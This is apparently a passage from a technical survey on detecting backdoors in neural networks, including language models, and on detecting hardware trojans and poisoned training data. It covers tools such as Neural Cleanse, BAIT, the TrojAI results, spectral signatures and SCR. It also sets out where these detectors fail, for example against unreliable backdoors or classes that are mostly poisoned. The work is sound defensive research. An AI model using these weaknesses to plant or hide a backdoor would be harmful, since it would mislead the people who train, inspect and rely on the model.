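ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a method from 2019, tests individual units inside the network. It takes a clean input, raises one unit's activation in steps, and records how the class scores change. A single unit should seldom determine the answer in a clean network, so ABS marks a unit as suspicious if it can push many different images into the same class.

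The program then searches for a pattern that produces this activation when added to a picture. If the pattern also makes the network assign other pictures to the suspected class, the inspector has evidence of a backdoor and an approximation of its trigger.

The hard part of MERO is finding inputs that bring a rare node to its rare value. ABS postpones this problem by setting the activation directly, and looks for an input only once it has a short list of suspicious units. But it relies on a single unit strongly influencing the attacker's class, so it may miss a backdoor that training has spread across many units.

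Reese and colleagues describe methods of this type as precise because they identify the units responsible, but note that checking every unit in a large model takes a lot of computation. ABS also raises false alarms. Reese and colleagues report that a later filter, Ex-Ray, improved ABS's overall accuracy by 17% to 41%.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, also from 2019, searches for the trigger without first looking for suspicious units. For each class, it asks how small a pattern can be and still make the network assign nearly every picture to that class. A picture x with the pattern added is

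x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p,

where p is the pattern and m is a mask that determines, for each pixel, how much of the pattern replaces the original picture. For a chosen class t, the program adjusts m and p to minimise

(error of the network on the pictures x′ if all are labelled t) + λ × (size of m).

λ sets how heavily the program penalizes large masks. The program repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. Making a clean network label every picture "ship" should take a large change, but a small mark is enough if the network has a backdoor to "ship". A class whose mask is much smaller than the others' is therefore suspicious.

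This comparison between classes substitutes for the missing golden reference, but it works poorly when there are only two classes, as with the film reviews in the federated experiments. The method also needs clean pictures to add the pattern to, which the clients have but the server does not. None of the seven defences in those experiments reconstructs triggers.

Searching every class separately takes a long time. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm as a faster alternative. It works on one class at a time and spends more effort on classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. In one backdoored model, the attacker's class already had the smallest mask after one round. In another, many classes had smaller masks than the attacker's until the fifth round, so an inspector who stopped early would have suspected the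 wrong class.

Text is harder because a program can't gradually change one word into another. PICCOLO, another method from TrojAI, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The program can adjust these probabilities gradually until some words stand out as likely triggers. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, and on two further attacks, it scored around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

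ABS and Neural Cleanse raise false alarms mainly because clean networks also have weaknesses that behave like triggers. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make the network answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". They are an example of the difficulty that Liu and colleagues identified in 2017, because finding a pattern that causes errors does not prove that anyone planted it.

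Ex-Ray is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It uses clean pictures of two classes to identify the internal features that distinguish them. If a reconstructed trigger relies mostly on those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. For example, if two people's faces differ only in the nose, a pattern that makes the network confuse them by changing the nose is probably not a planted trigger. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

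Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is a small, fixed mark. Reconstruction is less reliable if the trigger changes the whole picture, as a colour filter does, or if several triggers lead to the same class. A later method, FeatureRE, also searches among the network's internal features and detected backdoored image models with 93% accuracy, including some whose triggers changed the picture's style. But TrojAI researchers showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that resists reconstruction and is no less effective.

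### The TrojAI results

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI program in 2020. Its testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, kept some secret, and ran competing teams' detectors on the secret ones. This makes the results more convincing than those from tests in which researchers choose their own models.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table gives some of the scores that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for three of the teams.

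| Task and date of the round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
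| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The image rounds are the most relevant to the federated experiments, which also used small image classifiers. The best detectors scored a little above 0.9, so they ranked a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in slightly less than a tenth of pairs. Teams' scores in the same round differed by up to 0.32, so an inspector can't judge how well a particular tool works from the label "trigger inversion".

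The full list also favours the approach, because it covers only the 17 rounds in which Reese and colleagues considered the approach successful. Some of the listed detectors did not reconstruct a trigger. For example, SRI's perfect scores on game-playing agents came from a detector that measures how strongly each part of the input affects an agent's decisions.

The perfect scores on language models came from Purdue's detector, BAIT, which looks for the attacker's chosen output rather than the trigger. It adds a possible first word to many ordinary requests and records which words the model then gives the highest probability. The continuation normally depends on the request, but if the model has learned a fixed sentence from poisoned examples, the first word of that sentence tends to produce the rest of it regardless of the request. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared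 with 0.61 for methods that search for a trigger and an output together.

BAIT avoids the problem of rare triggers, at least for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. A classifier outputs only a single class, so BAIT would have no sentence to recover.

A backdoor can also be harder to detect if it works only some of the time. In the language-model round, the testers included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. The four best detectors had all scored 1.00, but when the testers later ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the weakest result was close to guessing. In a question-answering round, by contrast, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. The main federated attack on news items worked less than 80% of the time, so it would not have qualified for the original language-model round.

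Many of the detectors needed training on example models before they could classify a new one. For one image round, the testers supplied 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, an SRI method, rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of example models. A server operator using such a detector would need a similar collection, including models known to be clean.

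The examples would also have to resemble the model being inspected. Reese and colleagues found that detectors worked fairly well across different architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the properties of the trigger. Federated learning with distillation trains a model quite differently from ordinary training, so the scores above may not apply to it.

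The programme made progress on judging whether a single model has a backdoor when little data is available. One of its most successful approaches trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares their parameters with those of the suspect model. The differences tend to be larger if the suspect model has a backdoor. Most teams also adapted their methods to work with few poisoned examples or none.

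Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, and it remained useful as models grew. Weight analysis was faster but lost much of its effectiveness on large, complex models. Despite the perfect scores in 2024, Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters. Newer backdoors can also respond to an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, so detectors must consider far more possible triggers.

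### From a suspicious model back to the data

An inspector who finds a backdoor in the trained model still has to trace it to the delivered dataset. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was outside TrojAI's initial scope, and Reese and colleagues report only limited work on it.

The closest published test is a small experiment by Pei and colleagues. They took the 60,000 training pictures in a standard dataset of handwritten digits and relabelled 30% of the nines (roughly 1,800 pictures) as ones. They trained one network on the original data and another on the altered data, then used DeepXplore to generate pictures that the first network classified as nines and the second classified as ones. By searching the training set for the pictures most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled pictures.

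This method traces a difference in behaviour back to the examples that caused it, which is what an inspector of synthetic data would want. But the altered pictures had only wrong labels and no trigger, and all the errors were of the same kind. Pei and colleagues also don't report how many correctly labelled pictures their search picked out by mistake. The most important limitation is that the method depended on a second network trained on a clean copy of the same dataset, which a buyer of synthetic data doesn't have.

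## Power, timing and electromagnetic measurements

A tester can also look for a trojan by measuring a chip's side channels, which are physical by-products of its computation. These include the current the chip draws when its gates switch, the time its signals take to arrive, and the weak electromagnetic field its changing currents produce. A trojan's extra gates disturb these slightly even while it is dormant, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger, see a wrong output or read the design.

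### Fingerprinting a family of chips

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) sets out the basic procedure. The tester takes a few chips from a batch, applies the same inputs to each, and records the power use over time as a series of readings called a trace. Engineers then take these chips apart to confirm that they are genuine. If they are, their traces serve as a fingerprint of the whole family, and the tester can check the remaining chips against it without damaging them.

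The trace of a suspect chip is a sum:

trace = intended circuit + process variation + measurement noise + trojan (if there is one)

Process variation is the difference between chips made from the same layout, which arises because no two transistors come out exactly alike. Measurement noise changes from run to run, so averaging 100 runs reduces it to about a tenth. Process variation stays the same every time a given chip runs, so averaging does not reduce it, and the tester has to learn from the trusted chips what form it takes.

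Suppose trojan-free chips draw between 95 and 105 milliwatts, but each chip draws almost the same power at two particular moments. Across chips, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.02 milliwatts. A trojan that adds 0.1 milliwatts at the second moment is far too small to notice in the total power, but it shifts the difference by five standard deviations.

Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to whole traces with a statistical tool called the Karhunen–Loève expansion. It subtracts the average of the trusted traces and finds the patterns in which the chips still differ, ranked from the most variable to the least. Honest chips hardly differ at all in the patterns at the bottom of the ranking, so a small trojan has the best chance of standing out there. In its simplest form, the test for each pattern is

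score = (suspect chip's value − trusted chips' average) / (trusted chips' standard deviation),

and a score far from zero makes the chip suspicious.

The paper's trojans took up between 1.4% and 0.01% of the main circuit, which performed RSA encryption, and the method detected trojans as small as about 0.01%. These results come from power simulations with random variation added to the gates, not from manufactured chips. Ten extra gates in a chip of 100 million gates would make up 0.00001% of it, a thousandth of the smallest simulated trojan's share. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changing how such chips are designed.

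### How honest chips hide small trojans

Process variation can be very large. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, 2016) cites figures for an older manufacturing process in which leakage power varied twentyfold between chips and delays by 30%. It also notes that a trojan of a few gates might change a current of tens of amps by a few billionths of an amp or less, which even the most expensive instruments could hardly detect. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, which used detailed circuit simulations, identifies process variation as the main obstacle to power-based detection.

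Timing measurements have the same weakness. A trojan that reads a wire adds a small electrical load to it, which delays the signal. But Lyu and Mishra report in *Automated Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Delay-based Side Channel Analysis* that the difference in delay between clean and altered designs is negligible under existing techniques, partly because the test vectors do not exercise the right paths.

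Newer statistical tools have not removed the limit. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) trained a neural network on power traces from clean circuits to predict each reading from the previous 50. Poor predictions on a new circuit mean that its power use does not follow the normal pattern. The traces came from a public collection of real measurements on two circuit boards, with six trojans that took up 0.29% to 4.46% of their circuits. The method also needed traces from infected circuits to set how much error counts as suspicious.

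To find the smallest deviation their method could detect, Senevirathne and colleagues added random noise to clean traces. The method reliably flagged noise of at least 3% of the peak power, but was unreliable below that. Random noise imitates a trojan poorly, because a trojan's effect tends to repeat whenever the chip does the same work. The result also suggests that the method would falsely flag a clean chip if its measurements contained that much extra noise.

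### Tests that make rare nodes switch

A tester can't do much about process variation, but can choose inputs that make the trojan more active and the rest of the chip quieter. A trigger with eight rare conditions, each met one time in ten, fires once in 100 million random vectors. Some of the gates inside it, however, switch when only two or three of the conditions hold, and this uses power. Huang and colleagues measure how visible the effect is by

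relative switching = (extra switches caused by the trojan) / (switches in the clean circuit).

Their method, MERS ("multiple excitation of rare switching"), adapts MERO to this purpose. MERO counts how often each rare node takes its rare value, but power use depends on changes in value, so MERS counts how often each rare node switches from its usual value to its rare one between consecutive vectors. The search is otherwise the same as MERO's, with a quota of 1,000 switches for each rare node.

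These vectors also make the rest of the circuit busier. In the benchmark circuit c2670, total switching rose by 25% compared with random vectors, which partly cancelled the benefit. Huang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of reordering the finished test set. One puts similar vectors next to each other, so that few inputs change at a time. The other simulates every remaining vector as a possible next step and picks the one with the highest value of

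5 × (rare switches) − (total switches).

The table shows the change in the highest relative switching that a test set achieved, averaged over eight circuits with 1,000 random trojans in each.

| Order of the MERS vectors | Compared with random, 4 trigger nodes | Compared with random, 8 trigger nodes | Compared with MERO, 4 trigger nodes | Compared with MERO, 8 trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
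| Original | +10% | +19% | −24% | −12% |
| Similar vectors together | +138% | +108% | +53% | +41% |
| Chosen by simulation | +152% | +97% | +62% | +39% |

Without reordering, MERS did worse than MERO, which it was supposed to improve on. Chakraborty and colleagues had suggested that MERO's vectors would also help side-channel methods, and for eight-node triggers those vectors beat random vectors in seven of the eight circuits. One circuit, c3540, accounts for much of MERS's gains. Without it, the 97% in the last row falls to 71%.

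Even with the order chosen by simulation, an eight-node trojan added at best 0.7% to 1.2% to the switching in six of the eight circuits, none of which had more than 6,500 nodes. The same trojan would add a far smaller percentage to a commercial chip. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing a large chip into regions and exercising one at a time while the others are switched off. Their simulations counted switches and did not include process variation, so the gains describe signal strength, not the share of trojans a tester would detect. They still rely on golden chips to set the threshold between normal and suspicious chips.

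### Measuring a chip without a trusted one

A buyer of third-party IP has no golden chip. Measuring a whole batch and looking for outliers may catch a factory that altered some of the chips, but a supplier's trojan adds to the power use of every chip, so none stands out. Taking a few chips apart doesn't help either, because they match a layout that contains the trojan. A reference simulated from the supplier's source code would also include the trojan.

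The remaining option is to look for anomalies in the chip's own behaviour, for instance by comparing one region with another, or the same chip at different times. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, look for two distinct kinds of behaviour in a chip. They record the electromagnetic signal during many encryptions and turn each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time. They then use an image-recognition network to extract features from each picture, and statistical methods to reduce those features to one number per encryption.

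A clustering program then determines whether the numbers form one group or two. It treats the larger group as normal. The chip is suspicious if there is strong statistical evidence for a second group and that group makes up at least 20% of the encryptions. The measure of evidence weighs how much better two groups fit the numbers against the added complexity, and a value of 10 or more counts as strong. Tahghigh and Salmani tested a programmable chip running AES encryption, with and without trojans:

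| Circuit | Share in the second group | Evidence for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0% | −18.7 |
| Leaks the key after a certain sequence of inputs | 49.5% | 2,760 |
| Same, but triggered at two separate times | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| Disables encryption for one particular input | 21.2% | 194 |
| Disables encryption for any of several inputs | 35.2% | 135 |

The method flagged all four trojans and passed the clean circuit, but the researchers knew the triggers and activated the trojans often. Under realistic conditions, they expect a triggered trojan to show up in only 2% to 5% of recordings, and their own 20% rule would dismiss it. The method only narrowly caught the trojan that disables encryption for one input. According to the test schedule, that trojan was active in about 106 of 1,000 encryptions, so roughly half of the second group must have been normal encryptions, and without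 them the method would have missed the trojan. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would also have to find it first, which side channels were meant to make unnecessary. Recordings from a clean chip that alternates between two kinds of ordinary work might also form two groups.

In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) look for always-on trojans, including those in third-party IP, by analysing a chip's electromagnetic signal over time windows of different lengths. They describe the signal's statistical structure by the number of overlapping groups needed to model it, up to a maximum of ten. Because encryption goes through different phases, they expect a clean chip's structure to vary between runs and window lengths, and to vary less if a trojan is running constantly.

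The clean AES circuit seldom needed all ten groups. A circuit with a trojan that leaked the key often needed them at every length, and one with an independent ring of 101 gates needed them mainly over short stretches. Tahghigh and Salmani report these trends but give no detection rate and no threshold for calling a chip suspicious. They also had a clean version of the same circuit for comparison. A buyer would need to know how clean designs behave in general, which can't be established by measuring one clean circuit.

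### Measuring a running neural network

A chip running a neural network also has side channels, and changing the network's weights changes the currents in the chip. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this to check whether someone has tampered with a small network on a microcontroller, a simple processor used in devices such as sensors and wearables. The method is for a user who has licensed the network from its owner and can't see the weights.

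Before deployment, the user runs the network 500 times on one fixed input and records a trace of its power use each time. A filter keeps only the frequency at which the computation shows most clearly. One trace becomes the template, and the program calculates how closely each of the other 499 correlates with it. To check the network later, the user runs the same input five more times, and the program compares the new correlations with the old ones. A statistical test estimates how likely such a difference would be if nothing had changed, and the program raises an alarm if that probability is below a set threshold, such as 0.00001.

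Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on backdoors learned from data. They put a trigger on 20% of the training examples for one class and retrained each of four networks this way 100 times. With five traces, Michscan detected all 400 backdoored versions and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of the unaltered networks. It also detected every network in which they had changed some training labels or flipped a few bits in memory.

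The false-alarm rate is less certain than these figures suggest. A threshold of 0.00001 should produce about one false alarm in 100,000 checks, regardless of the number of traces. But with three traces, the program wrongly flagged between 26% and 77% of unaltered networks. Paul and Zuzak explain that the test needs at least five traces to be valid, but an error this large suggests that the calculated probabilities do not describe the real variation between measurements.

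The bigger problem for a buyer is that Michscan relies on the network being clean when it arrives, so a backdoor present on delivery becomes part of the reference template. The method also detects any kind of change, and even a single altered bit was enough. A network retrained on clean data would probably fail too, because its weights would differ, but Paul and Zuzak did not test this. In federated learning, the model changes every round, so a template would be out of date almost immediately. A server that has the weights can detect tampering between rounds more simply by comparing cryptographic hashes.

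Larger processors also give off usable signals. In *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations*, Yilmaz and Keromytis (2024) held a probe near two Nvidia graphics processors running a network that recognises military aircraft. They altered the network in several ways and measured how far its signal moved from that of the unaltered version, the golden reference. Setting some weights to zero changed the signal mainly while the processor computed the affected layer. Adding random noise to the weights also changed the signal in later layers.

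Yilmaz and Keromytis did not test a learned backdoor. They argue that noise can stand in for an attack because retraining a large network changes its weights in a way that resembles random noise. But training on poisoned examples changes the weights together towards a particular result and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. Random noise reduced accuracy from 86.5% to as little as 50% in their experiments, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Zeroing a fifth of the units in a layer reduced accuracy by only about two points, but the probe often missed this kind of change when it affected a small part of a convolutional layer, which image classifiers use to find local features.

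Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis, uses voltage sensors inside a programmable chip to identify which network is running on it. The method needs the weights of the network it is looking for. It estimates the power that an input will use as

predicted power = sum over all layers of (size of the weighted sums + size of the outputs).

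A program then designs 128 inputs that look unlike the network's training data and should make this particular network use either a lot of power or very little. If the chip's power use is high and low on the expected inputs, the chip is probably running that network.

Meyers tested two types of network, five of each, on two devices and at temperatures from 0 to 45 °C. The right network matched the prediction for 91% to 100% of the inputs and the wrong ones for 38% to 70%, so a threshold of 90% identified every network correctly. Ordinary test pictures did not work as a fingerprint because the networks' responses to them were too similar. These experiments compared separately trained networks and did not include a backdoored copy.

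The thesis also uses power readings to flag unusual inputs while a network is running, by comparing them with the range of readings from ordinary inputs on the same network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary handwritten digits, the method rejected all images of pure noise, but accepted 13% of grey photographs, 31% of pictures of clothing and 67% of digits that had been rotated or marked, for example with lines or stripes. Meyers did not test backdoor triggers this way. A small mark in a corner changes a picture less than most of these alterations, so many pictures with triggers would probably pass.

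Other experiments in the thesis concern attacks on power use. Training can make a network's outputs easier to read from its power consumption, and malicious updates in federated learning can make a model waste power while it stays almost as accurate. Measuring power is an obvious way to look for the second kind of attack. A backdoor learned from synthetic data doesn't need to change the model's power use, though it may do so as a side effect of changing the weights.

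### What a buyer of synthetic data could measure

The model that generates the data usually runs on the supplier's machines, where the buyer can't attach a probe. Paul and Zuzak note that customers of the large cloud services have no access to power traces. A method that detects altered weights would also find nothing if the attacker had tampered only with the request.

A stored dataset draws no power and emits nothing, so chip fingerprinting cannot literally be applied to it before training. An inspector could measure a computer while it reads the examples or trains on them, but the measurements would reflect the data only indirectly, and the inspector can already read the data exactly.

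The server can measure the model it has trained, but it has no clean model to compare it with. Even if it had several, the differences between them could hide the effect of a backdoor, as process variation hides the effect of a trojan in chips. Meyers's fingerprints worked because separately trained networks of the same type respond very differently to unusual inputs. Those differences help identify a stolen network, but they also make one clean network a poor reference for another.

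A measurement would also provide less information than the server can already collect. A power reading is a noisy total over many units, whereas the server can record every unit's activation on any input. Activation statistics are therefore a looser but more practical counterpart to a chip's fingerprint.

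## Statistical traces that poisoned examples leave

Since 2018, researchers have used the activations of trained networks to find poisoned examples. In most of these methods, the inspector trains a network on the suspect data and records a late layer's activations for every training example. The inspector then removes the examples whose activations are unusual for their class and retrains the network.

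This resembles side-channel analysis only in that the inspector infers something hidden from indirect measurements. Activations don't have the noise and process variation that limit power measurements. Chip fingerprinting also relies on trusted chips, but the first data filters used no trusted examples, so they depend on the poison standing out within its class.

### Splitting each class into two groups

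Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored network can give the same label for two different reasons. It labels an ordinary picture of a ship "ship" because of the features it has learned for ships, but labels a marked picture of a dog "ship" because of the mark. Its activations should therefore differ between the two pictures.

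Activation clustering takes the last hidden layer's activations for all the examples in a class, compresses them to ten numbers per example, and sorts the examples into two groups with a standard clustering program. On handwritten digits, with 10% to 33% of a class poisoned, the groups matched the real split between poisoned and clean examples almost perfectly. Clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate when 10% of the class was poisoned, so most of the separation comes from what the network learns in training. The method also made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews.

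The clustering program always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so the inspector still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this.

The most reliable test trains a new network without the suspect group and then has it classify the removed examples:

score = (examples assigned to the label they came with) / (examples assigned to the most common other class)

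A score below 1 suggests that a group is poisoned, because the new network has not learned the trigger and classifies the marked dogs as dogs. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. The test requires extra training for every group, and it would probably fail on poisoned examples with correct labels, since the new network would predict those same labels.

A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the groups. If 15% of a class is poisoned, one group should contain about 15% of the examples, while clean classes usually split more evenly. But two clean classes split 30 to 70, almost the same as a class of traffic signs with 30% poison, which split 29 to 71.

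The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are. The ten clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and the ten poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.12 would pass every clean class but miss two poisoned ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found much more overlap in networks whose backdoors arose without poisoning, with many sets of clean pictures scoring higher than sets that included triggered pictures.

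Poisoned and clean images are also hard to separate when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes this for single-pixel triggers in CIFAR-10 images.

One advantage of the method is that an inspector can examine the groups it produces. For the film reviews, Chen and colleagues listed the most characteristic words of each group. The smaller group's list contained the trigger and words of praise that looked out of place in reviews labelled negative.

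### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every example a score instead of dividing the class into groups. They took their tools from robust statistics, which deals with estimates from partly corrupted data. For each class, a program calculates the average activations and the direction v in which the activations vary most. The score of an example is

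score = ((its activations − class average) · v)²,

where the dot means that only the part of the difference along v counts. The program removes the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose a class contains eight clean pictures and two poisoned ones, and the network represents each picture with two activations. Two clean pictures lie at each of the points (−1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (1, −2), and both poisoned pictures lie at (5, 0). The class average is (1, 0). The squared distances from this average add up to 48 for the first activation and 32 for the second, so v points along the first. Both poisoned pictures score (5 − 1)² = 16, while the clean ones score 4 or 0.

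If there is only one poisoned picture, the two sums are about 30 and 32, and v points along the second activation. The poisoned picture then scores 0 and every clean one scores 4. The filter would remove clean pictures and keep the poisoned one.

The method therefore needs enough poison, far enough from the clean examples, to determine the main direction. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if

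(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6 × variance / (poisoned share of the class),

where the variance is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The method can also work below this limit, as it did with two poisoned pictures in the example. But an attacker may not need much poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports that attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

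In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Before filtering, the triggers worked 74% to nearly 100% of the time. After filtering and retraining, their success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate on a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, too few to sustain the backdoor.

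The inspector has to give the program an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the program removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 pictures from the ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. It would remove just as many from a dataset with no poison, so the inspector can't tell from the removal whether the supplier delivered poisoned data.

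It also means that the filter can fail without warning. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned pictures that resemble clean pictures from the target class. The filter selected 135 of 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it selected none of the poisoned pictures, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search.

### Filters based on training loss and labels

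Another clue is how quickly a network learns each example. A network usually learns to link a mark to a class more easily than it learns what a ship looks like, so poisoned examples tend to have a low loss (a small training error) early in training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the network to unlearn them.

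Some clean examples are as easy to learn as poisoned ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that a fixed loss threshold therefore can't separate the two precisely. Its method first strengthens the backdoor. It selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a larger share of poison than the full dataset, and makes the network unlearn the other half. More of the poisoned examples then have a low loss, and the resulting network serves as a reference for filtering the data. These steps don't require any examples known to be clean.

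Filters can also check whether a label fits its example. A nearest-neighbour filter does this by comparing each label with those of the most similar examples. A dog labelled "ship" should stand out among correctly labelled dogs. But if the inspector measures similarity with a network trained on the same delivered data, the mislabelled dogs that carry the trigger may lie closest to one another. Their labels all agree, so the filter can miss them.

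A common check for captioned pictures measures how well each caption matches its picture. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested one such filter, based on CLIPScore, on 19 poisoned datasets. The CLIPScore filter found 36.5% of the poisoned examples on average. TraceGuard's own filter, which combines several kinds of evidence, found at least 90% in every dataset.

The same comparison included a filter called Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples, which found only 7.4%. It appears to be the method from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which looks for outliers among captioned pictures. In that paper's tests, most poisoned examples were clearly separate from clean ones, and removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data was an effective defence. The gap between the two results suggests that success depends heavily on the attack. The earlier paper also describes deciding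 how much to remove as a challenging question.

### The strongest recent filters

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the best published results on images. Its filter needs 30 clean pictures per class. For each suspect picture, it finds the weighted average of the clean pictures in the same class whose activations come closest to the suspect's, then subtracts this average. The remainder is the part that clean examples can't explain.

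A large remainder may mean only that a picture is unusual, so the program looks for a shift that many pictures in a class share. It flags a class if its shift is much larger than the typical shift in the other classes. It then removes the pictures in that class that lie furthest along the shift, using a threshold calculated from the clean pictures.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It found more than 99.7% of the poisoned pictures on average in each dataset, and wrongly removed between 0.2% and 2% of the clean ones. Eight other filters averaged between 33% and 87%. One of them, SPECTRE, an improved version of spectral signatures, found 86% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on the other two, even though the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned pictures.

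SCR also flagged no class in the three original, clean datasets, so it removed nothing from them. Without the comparison between classes, the filter wrongly removed 47% to 63% of the clean pictures. SCR assumes that the attacker has only one target class.

When few examples are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can flag many clean ones. In one test with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, SCR found about 491 of the 500 poisoned pictures but also removed about 505 clean ones. Losing those clean pictures hardly matters for training, but an inspector trying to prove that the data was poisoned would have to separate them from the poisoned ones.

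For text, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change a language model. They calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on the example would make to the weights of the model's last layer. They then break it down into its 16 strongest independent directions and calculate p1 to p16, the share of the total strength in each. The score is

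score = −(p1·log p1 + … + p16·log p16) / log 16.

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher, and suggest the reason is that the model must learn both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger from them. The program sets its threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if the distribution has no clear peaks.

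With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, and none of the backdoors worked after training on the filtered data. But on one dataset, WebQA, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. An older filter, GraCeFul, found only about 89% of the poisoned examples in WebQA but removed almost no clean ones. The backdoor still failed, so a filter can stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned example.

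All four attacks taught the model to add the same sentence to its answers. The poisoned news items in the federated experiments had only a false topic label, a kind of poison that Zhao and colleagues did not test. Their filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so it could process 10,000 examples in less than ten minutes.

### Why a server without real data is badly placed

| Filter | Clean data needed | Poisoned share tested | How failure shows |
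|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | None, but it helps to set a threshold | 10–33% of a class | Clean and poisoned classes get similar scores |
| Spectral signatures | None, but needs a limit on the number poisoned | 250 or 500 pictures added to a class of 5,000 | The filter removes clean examples and leaves poison |
| SCR | 30 examples per class | 0.1–5% of the dataset in the main tests | It removes too many clean pictures from a flagged class |
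| GradSentry | None, but needs a pretrained language model | 1–90% of the dataset | It removes many clean examples |

The best image filter in the table needs clean data, which the server doesn't have. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) notes that most leading methods for removing backdoors from trained models also assume access to a small clean dataset. Attempts to use less clean data have brought some improvement, but recent evaluations still find that having enough of it is important.

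SCR would need 300 clean pictures for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100, where the whole synthetic dataset in the federated experiments contained only 10,000. The clients can't share their real pictures, and a second synthetic dataset from the same supplier might contain the same poison. Someone could check a few hundred pictures by hand, but might overlook a faint trigger.

Without clean examples, a filter needs another standard for normal data, and it often relies on the assumption that most of each class is clean. The main federated attack probably violated this assumption. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all 1,800 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures carried the target label. If the classes were equal in size before the attack, the target class had only 1,000 clean pictures, so 64% of it was poisoned. The same calculation gives about 95% for CIFAR-100 and 37.5% for the news items.

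If most of the examples in a class are poisoned, activation clustering with the size test would treat the clean pictures as the suspicious minority. The proof for spectral signatures also covers only classes in which less than half of the examples are poisoned. If the poisoning makes class sizes very unequal, counting the labels would provide a clue. *RPP* (2026) presents a filter with a mathematical guarantee, designed for both balanced and unbalanced datasets.

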